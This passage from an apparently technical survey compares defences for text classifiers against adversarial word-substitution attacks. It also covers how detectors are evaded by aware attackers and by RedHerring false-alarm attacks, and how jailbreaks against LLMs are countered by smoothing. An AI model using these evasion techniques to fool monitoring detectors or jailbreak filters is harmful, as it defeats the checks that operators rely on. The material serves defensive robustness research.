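Suppose a film review has two possible labels and an attacker can change three of its words. The classifier labels 80% of the review's random copies correctly and 20% incorrectly, so the gap between the classes is 0.60.

| Three smallest overlaps | T | Gap needed | Share of copies that must be right | Certified at 80%? |
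|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 96%, 98% | 0.894 | 0.21 | Over 61% | Yes |
| 80%, 85%, 90% | 0.612 | 0.78 | Over 89% | No |
| 70%, 80%, 85% | 0.476 | 1.05 | Impossible | No |

A review without a certificate may still resist every attack. The bound uses only the label probabilities, and Ye and colleagues proved that it can't be improved without more information about the classifier.

The certificate depends on several assumptions:

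- The attacker only swaps words for synonyms in a known table. Misspellings, insertions and words from outside the table invalidate it.
- The synonym relation works in both directions, and a word's perturbation set is the same size as those of its synonyms.
- SAFER has to estimate g from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

The synonym table is also the weak point in practice. With BERT on IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the test reviews against an attacker who could change every word. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 39.5%. The two results are compatible because TextFooler took its synonyms from a different source. Li and colleagues also used summed logits, which the certificate does not cover.

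The size of the perturbation sets involves a trade-off. Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms outwards from each word and keep at most K words, the closest ones. These are their results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum set size (K) | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
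| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

If a chain contains fewer than K words, all of its members share one perturbation set, so their overlap is 100% and swapping them has no effect on the vote. A larger K makes this more common, which narrows the gap between benign and certified accuracy, but it also allows replacements that are only distantly related to the original word. SAFER with a large K therefore resembles SEM with random words in place of fixed codes, and it has the same problem of deciding where to end a cluster.

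Interval bound propagation can also produce certificates, by tracking the range of possible word vectors through the network layer by layer. The best such method certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews and 14.0% of Amazon reviews, compared with 81.2% and 24.9% for SAFER with a convolutional network. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) points out that interval methods don't apply to models that read characters or parts of words. SAFER can protect BERT, which reads parts of words, because SAFER needs only the model's output labels.

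### Why RS&V has no certificate

RS&V's algorithm resembles SAFER's, but SAFER's proof does not apply to it. RS&V does not require the synonym sets of related words to be the same size or to overlap much. If a word and the attacker's replacement each have eight possible substitutes and share four, the overlap is 50%. One such swap raises the gap that the proof requires to 1.0, which no text can exceed.

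Summing logits is another obstacle because SAFER's bound limits only how many copies can change their label, and a few copies with extreme logits can outweigh all the rest.

RS&V also uses too few copies for a strong statistical claim. If all 25 copies receive the correct label, the 99% lower confidence limit for g is 0.01^(1/25), or about 0.83. With two classes, a certificate requires g to exceed 0.5 + (1 − T), so 1 − T would have to be below 0.33 even after a unanimous vote.

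An operator could remove these obstacles by using SAFER's perturbation sets, replacing every word independently, counting labels and drawing more copies. Ye and colleagues also recommend training the classifier on randomly substituted texts, because otherwise it may be less accurate on the copies. The result would be SAFER with RS&V's alarm added, and it would lose RS&V's advantage of working without retraining.

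RanMASK avoids the synonym table by hiding random words. If every changed word is hidden, the benign and attacked texts produce the same copy. For a text of L words with d changed words, where each copy leaves u words visible, the chance that at least one changed word remains visible is

1 − C(L − d, u) / C(L, u).

The chance that at least one changed word remains visible takes the place of 1 − T. In a 40-word news item with 90% of the words hidden, four remain visible. This chance is 10% if one word was changed and 36% if four were, so a certificate is possible if the classifier can still label most copies correctly. With 5% hidden, a single changed word remains visible in 95% of copies, and no certificate is possible.

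In tests by Li and colleagues on AG's News, raising the share of words RanMASK hides from 5% to 90% lowered its accuracy on benign text from 94.5% to 91.7%. With summed logits, the same change raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 21.5% to 37.9%.

Chai and colleagues object that certified methods treat every word as equally likely to change, whereas attackers choose the most influential ones. This is a fair criticism of how the methods use their copies, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, which covers every permitted choice of words, including the most damaging.

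### Retraining, accuracy, cost and alarms

The table compares what the defences require from the operator. Changes in benign accuracy are in percentage points relative to the undefended BERT in the same study. The figures for UMPS come from Ge and colleagues, those for RS&V from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Li and colleagues, who used 100 copies per text on AG's News and 16 on IMDB.

| Defence | Retraining | Benign accuracy, AG's News | Benign accuracy, IMDB | Work per text | Reports an attack |
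|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Yes | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1 call | No |
| FreeLB++ | Yes | +0.6 | +1.1 | 1 call | No |
| ASCC | Yes | −2.2 | −4.3 | 1 call | No |
| DNE | Yes | −0.6 | −1.7 | 16 or 100 calls | No |
| SAFER | Yes | −0.2 | −0.6 | 16 or 100 calls | No |
| RanMASK | Yes | −2.8 | +0.2 | 16 or 100 calls | No |
| UMPS | No | Not tested | −1.7 | 100 gradient steps and a language model | No |
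| RS&V | No | −0.3 | +0.2 | 26 calls | Yes |

FreeLB++ has the best combination of benign accuracy and inference speed. It requires about 30 backward passes per text in each training epoch on AG's News, but the trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one. RS&V's clearest advantages are that it works with a classifier the operator can't retrain and that it reports suspected attacks.

If a defence corrects attacks without reporting them, a platform can't use it to spot an account that keeps submitting altered spam. Most voting defences could flag suspected attacks with little extra computation by comparing the voted label with the classifier's original one, as RS&V does. For SAFER or Sample Shielding, this would take one extra classifier call, although the false alarm rate would need testing.

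*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) describes a system that detects attacks by comparing two models and rewrites only the texts it flags. The system replaces random words or translates the text into another language and back, making new versions until a statistical test finds enough support for one label. This repaired about 80% of adversarial texts. Rewriting only flagged texts saves the work of rewriting most ordinary ones, but the system doesn't repair attacks that the detector misses. The paper argues for repairing suspicious texts instead of rejecting them, partly because an attacker could overload a system that rejects them all.

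### Which results are comparable

On AG's News, BERT has 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler with FreeLB++ and a restored accuracy of 92.5% with RS&V. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that RS&V is nearly twice as effective. Li and colleagues let TextFooler search against the model defended by FreeLB++, and the attack reduced an undefended BERT to 19.1% accuracy. In RS&V's main test, the attacker was unaware of the detector, so the adversarial texts were chosen to fool BERT alone. The attack also left BERT with 61.3% accuracy before any correction, so RS&V had fewer errors to correct.

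Wang and colleagues compared RS&V only with other detectors, so their results don't show whether it is better than adversarial training or smoothing. Chai and colleagues compared the general approaches more directly, but did not include RS&V. They protected the same BERT rumour classifier in several ways and assumed the attacker knew the details of the system. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

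| Defence | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | TFAdjusted (synonyms) | TREPAT (rephrasing) | ExplainDrive (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| FAT | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Training on adversarial texts | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Detection and restoration | 31.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% |
| One clean-up by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
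| Average over paraphrases | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

The detector in the fifth row, which restores the texts it flags, resisted all four attacks better than adversarial training or SAFER did. This is evidence that detection can compete with robust training even when the attacker knows about the defence. However, this detector differs from RS&V, and the result comes from one small dataset.

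The last row is the method Chai and colleagues propose. Having a language model write the copies helped much more than SAFER's random synonyms, probably because the model can rewrite a phrase or correct a misspelling that a thesaurus doesn't contain. Using the model takes far more computation than looking up synonyms. A single clean-up worked better against rephrasing than averaging over several paraphrases.

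### Combining a detector with robust training

Wang and colleagues call RS&V "orthogonal" to methods that make the classifier itself more robust, and suggest that operators could combine the two. The algorithm allows this, since RS&V works with any classifier that outputs scores, but Wang and colleagues did not test the combination.

In the closest experiment, Chai and colleagues averaged five classifiers' predictions over paraphrases, then removed adversarial training from the system. Against known attacks, accuracy on PHEME was 81.7% without adversarial training, 84.2% when the five classifiers had it, and 85.6% when the network that weights their predictions also had it. Against an attack absent from training, the corresponding accuracies were 79.3%, 82.5% and 82.9%.

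Voting over altered copies and adversarial training therefore work together, and in this case the gain was about three to four percentage points. The experiment supports the claim about RS&V only indirectly, because the copies were paraphrases and the system did not flag any inputs as adversarial. RAPID, described earlier, trains a classifier and a detector together but uses a different correction method.

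SAFER and DNE also combine the two ideas by training the classifier on the same kind of random change that they use in the vote. Training on random substitutions should help RS&V too, since the classifier will mislabel fewer copies because of poor synonyms, which should reduce false alarms.

The effect on attacked texts is harder to predict, because robust training changes which attacks succeed. It may stop the fragile attacks that RS&V would have corrected and leave those that change more words or the meaning. This could matter a lot for BERT on AG's News, where TextFooler left the ordinary model with 20.5% accuracy and the FAT-trained model with 62.3% in the test by Yang and colleagues. In the RS&V paper's tests on the same dataset, RS&V recovered about 89% of the accuracy that BERT had lost.

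| Classifier | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.9% | 20.5% | 89% | 86.7% |
| FAT | 95.1% | 62.3% | 89% | 91.5% |
| FAT, harder attacks remain | 95.1% | 62.3% | 74% | 86.6% |

The final accuracies are hypothetical because they combine results from two studies. If RS&V corrects the remaining attacks equally well, the combination gains about five points, but the gain disappears if RS&V corrects only 74% of them. An experiment could settle this by attacking an ordinary classifier and a robust one, then measuring RS&V's detection rate, false alarm rate and restored accuracy on each.

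### Voting over altered prompts

Similar defences can protect large language models from jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, a separate check decides which answers comply with the harmful request, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. This is effective against automatically generated strings of odd characters, which often stop working after a few changes. SmoothLLM also has a theoretical guarantee, but it assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of the string's characters have changed.

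A jailbreak written in ordinary language may not break so easily. As with class labels, voting helps only if the attack fails on most of the altered copies. Semantic smoothing, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt instead of changing characters. This can remove a trick that depends on exact wording, but a persuasive story or role-play may still work after a good paraphrase. The 2025 results of Chai and colleagues suggest a similar limit, although they concern a classifier. Averaging over paraphrases reduced the success of misspelling attacks by 72%, but reduced the success of attacks that rephrase the text by only 46%.

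Voting also takes more computation for prompts than for labels, because the model has to write a full answer to every copy. If the substitutions damage an ordinary question, the answer can be poor. A classifier's scores can be added together, but a chatbot's answers need another model or a set of rules to decide which are harmful. Mistakes in that check can change the vote even if altering the prompt has stopped the attack.

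## Attackers who know about the detector

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker did not know about the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested RS&V against an attacker who knows about it and searches for adversarial examples against the classifier and the detector together. They used the Word-CNN, AG's News and the same five attacks. They left out DISP because running its extra models throughout an attack would have taken too much computation. The table shows the percentage of texts with the correct final label.

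| Attack | No detector | FGWS: unaware attacker | FGWS: aware attacker | RS&V: unaware attacker | RS&V: aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 34.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

The paper's main table gives 24.8% instead of 34.8% for TextFooler with no detector. The table's average of 36.8% is correct only with 24.8%, so 34.8% is probably a misprint.

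FGWS loses most of its value against an attacker who knows about it. Its average accuracy falls from 77.1% to 47.6%, probably because the attacker can avoid the rare words that FGWS replaces. RS&V's average falls only from 86.0% to 84.8%. Because RS&V always outputs the voted label, its figures measure the accuracy of the vote, not of the alarm. A text that fools the vote can still raise an alarm if the classifier gives the text a different label before substitution.

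Wang and colleagues suggest that RS&V resists the attack because its randomness makes good solutions harder to find. This plausibly explains why the search fails, but wordings that reliably evade the detector may still exist, and a better search might find them.

### How noise misleads a search

An attack such as TextFooler compares candidate swaps by how far each one lowers the score of the correct class. With RS&V in place, the score changes from run to run even if the text stays the same. Suppose the margins of individual copies have a standard deviation of σ. The average over 25 copies then has a standard deviation of σ/5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.28σ. A swap that lowers the true average margin by 0.1σ would appear to lower it in only 64% of comparisons. If the attacker averaged 16 votes of 25 copies each for every text, the figure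 would be 92%.

Noise can also make a failed attack look successful. Suppose the vote mislabels each of 50 candidate texts in 5% of runs. An attack that tries all 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong label, and will probably stop when it does. But if run again, RS&V would label the chosen text correctly 95% of the time. The measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers count the first wrong label or test the finished text again.

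The HLA result may reflect this problem. HLA uses only labels, so a random label flip can send its search in the wrong direction. RS&V's accuracy was 1.3 points higher when HLA searched against the detector than when it searched without accounting for it, even though an aware attacker could have reused the texts from the unaware attack. A difference this small could also be due to chance.

### What happened to randomised image defences

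Research on images gives good reason to suspect that when an attack fails, the defence has only confused the attack's search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven gave attacks misleading or unusable gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its developers' strongest attack had left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

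The closest image counterpart to RS&V is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. Its developers reported a 71.4% detection rate against an attack that averaged over the noise. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that this attack had the wrong objective, because it produced images that the model classified with abnormally high confidence. They made adversarial images that resembled benign ones in both confidence and stability under noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%. They also weakened the other 12 defences they studied, nearly all of which had already been tested against attackers who knew about the defence.

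*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Instability under random synonym substitution could also turn out not to be intrinsic. Existing attacks produce unstable texts, but nobody has shown that every adversarial text must be unstable.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a misled search. For example, an attacker with less access does better than one with more, or an attack fails on some inputs even when it can change them without limit. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still get its results because of a misled search.

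Attackers can sometimes beat a randomised defence just by searching more slowly or for longer. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five randomised image defences using ordinary attacks that don't average over the randomness at each step. The attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the images when they took smaller steps or ran for longer, because the noise partly averaged out over the search.

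### Does voting remove the benefit of randomness?

Gao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument against such defences. A classifier is invariant to a random change if it gives every version of an input the same label. A defence needs this invariance to stay accurate on benign inputs, but if the classifier is perfectly invariant, the defence has no effect.

They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, one centred on +1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns each number to a class by its sign, and an attacker can shift a number by up to ε. The defence adds random noise centred on +1. The table shows the results of their formulas for ε = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

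| Classifier | Benign accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise lowers accuracy under attack (last column) because the classifier makes more mistakes before any attack. It still appears to help on the measure of robustness that Gao and colleagues use (third column). The majority vote restores benign accuracy and removes this apparent gain in robustness.

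This doesn't prove that RS&V's vote is useless, because voting over synonyms can move the decision boundary, whereas voting in the example restores the original boundary exactly. If two words have nearly the same synonym set, the vote treats them almost alike even when the classifier does not. SAFER's certificate relies on this effect, and Gao and colleagues accept that random noise can help certify a prediction.

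Li and colleagues' test of SAFER, described earlier, is the most relevant evidence from text. When TextFooler searched against a version of SAFER that sums logits, as RS&V does, accuracy on AG's News was 31.8%. SAFER used 100 copies per text, so its scores had about half as much random variation as they would with RS&V's 25. The classifier, its training and the synonym lists also differed, so RS&V's accuracy would not necessarily fall as far. But the result is reason to doubt that RS&V would keep its 85.0% accuracy against a thorough search.

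### What a detector's claim implies

It may seem easier to detect an attack than to classify the attacked input correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small if computing time is ignored. Suppose a detector labels a benign input correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. It can then serve as a classifier that is robust up to distance ε/2:

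1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an accepted input when the attacker has moved the input by no more than ε/2, because the benign original is within ε/2 of the modified input. Any other accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no additional training data.

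The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. For text, the distance could be the smallest number of synonym steps that turns one text into the other. A detector that is reliable against six steps would give a slow classifier that is reliable against three steps.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results claimed for 14 image detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under an attack for which the best robust classifier reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every possible attack.

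RS&V needs no such conversion, because it gives a label even when it flags a text. Its 85.0% accuracy under TextFooler is therefore already a claim about robust classification, and it comes from a small convolutional network with no robust training. FreeLB++ reached 51.5% with BERT. The attack limits differed, but the gap is still large enough that RS&V needs a stronger test before anyone concludes that random synonyms work better than robust training.

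### What a fair test would report

A fair test would separate the strength of the vote from the difficulty of searching against it. It would average over the randomness in three places:

- **During the search.** The test should judge each candidate by its average result over many independent sets of substituted copies.
- **In the final score.** Researchers should run the finished text through the detector again with fresh copies, and report how often the label is wrong.
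- **Across attacks.** Each attack should run several times, and a text should count as safe only if it resists all of them.

RS&V's lowest accuracy under any one aware attack is 81.4%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can try all five could be much lower, because the attacks may succeed on different texts. RS&V labels 91.3% of benign texts correctly, and each attack lowers this by between 1.9 and 9.9 points. These reductions add up to 32.6 points, so if no two attacks succeeded on the same text, RS&V would label only 58.7% of texts correctly under all five. Its true accuracy under all five lies between 58.7% and 81.4%.

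The test results should also include the attacker's query budget, which Wang and colleagues don't give for these attacks. A useful report would give the number of votes the attacker could request per text, the number of classifier calls each vote took, and whether the attacker saw scores or only labels. It would also show accuracy at several budgets. If accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, a larger one could reduce it further.

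Such a test requires a lot of computation but is possible. In the study by Yin and colleagues, TextFooler made an average of 334 queries per AG's News text. With 16 votes per query and 25 copies per vote, an attack would require an average of 133,600 classifier calls per text. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for BERT, this takes about eight minutes per text, or 27 hours for 200 texts.

Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. An online service, however, can actually limit queries. Gao and colleagues say that randomness hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries, but that an attacker may be able to work out the random process and simulate it locally, where the service's limit doesn't apply. RS&V's randomness can therefore slow attackers down,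 but an operator should not rely on it against someone who can run a copy of the system.

### The VoteTRANS test

VoteTRANS, the detector that votes one word at a time, has also faced an aware attacker. Nguyen-Son and colleagues had PWWS try to fool both a convolutional network and its detector. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Dataset | No detector | WDR | VoteTRANS |
|---|---|---|---|
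| AG's News | 88.8% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| IMDB | 100% | 16.4% | 4.3% |

VoteTRANS isn't random, so noise can't explain these results. But they cover only one attack, PWWS, and Nguyen-Son and colleagues say little about how they adapted it. PWWS makes a single greedy pass through the words, guided by the classifier's probabilities. If the detector's only feedback was whether it had flagged the text, the attack had no way to measure which swaps brought the text closer to evading detection. The test shows that a simple extension of PWWS fails, which is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack designed for VoteTRANS would be.

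### Attacks that provoke false alarms

An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to discredit it. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that makes the detector raise an alarm while leaving the classifier's label correct. A moderator who keeps finding correctly labelled texts among the flagged ones may stop trusting the detector, and the company may replace it or switch it off. Ordinary attacks on the classifier would then work again.

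RedHerring adds words that fit the sentence, for example changing "make the formula feel fresh" in a film review to "make the formula feel more fresh". The classifier still gives the correct label with 93% confidence, but the WDR detector reports an attack with 80% confidence. The attacker needs to see the scores of both the classifier and the detector, which a moderation service would rarely reveal.

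Rusert tested three detectors on AG's News, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, with three classifiers for each dataset in the main comparison. The detectors were WDR and FGWS, described above, and UAPAD, which checks whether a fixed disturbance, the same for every text, changes the label. All the test texts were benign before RedHerring altered them, so detection accuracy here is the share that raise no alarm. The false alarm rates below are calculated from those accuracies and averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier.

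| Detector | Average drop in detection accuracy | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 38.7 points | 24.5% | 63.2% |
| FGWS | 62.3 points | 17.3% | 79.6% |
| UAPAD | 39.0 points | 23.4% | 62.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the drop for UAPAD as 36 or 37 points, but the individual results average 39.0. The paper's list of false positive rates mostly repeats the drops in accuracy, so it understates how many of the altered texts were flagged.

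RedHerring raised the classifiers' accuracy by 3 to 8 points because it rejects words that would cause a wrong label. The attack worked best on short texts. FGWS's detection accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell by an average of 70 points, to between 6.5% and 20.9%.

Three people saw the classifier's and detector's labels for 120 texts and judged whether each text was part of an attack. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts attacked with PWWS and 41% of RedHerring texts. This supports the idea that RedHerring undermines trust, although the judges agreed only moderately with one another. The conclusion also depends on whether flagging a RedHerring text counts as a false alarm. Somebody did alter these texts to manipulate the system, so an operator looking for signs of probing might want to see them.

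Rusert proposes a confidence check that cancels an alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a threshold. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance. For FGWS on AG's News, the check raised detection accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered it on PWWS texts from 96.8% to 88.9%. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts added only 5 to 9 points.

The confidence check creates a new weakness, because it also cancels correct alarms about adversarial texts that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. The far-boundary tests described earlier showed that TextFooler can produce such texts with little loss of success. The check therefore suits an operator who worries more about wasted moderation time than missed attacks.

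Rusert leaves detectors that use randomness, such as RS&V, to future work. RS&V may be harder to trigger than WDR or FGWS, because it raises an alarm only when the vote changes the label, and it may replace the added words in many copies. But UAPAD also raises an alarm only when the label changes, and RedHerring still made it flag most texts. An alarm triggered by an attacker would also do more damage with RS&V if the operator applies its corrections automatically, because a wrong voted label would replace the classifier's correct one.
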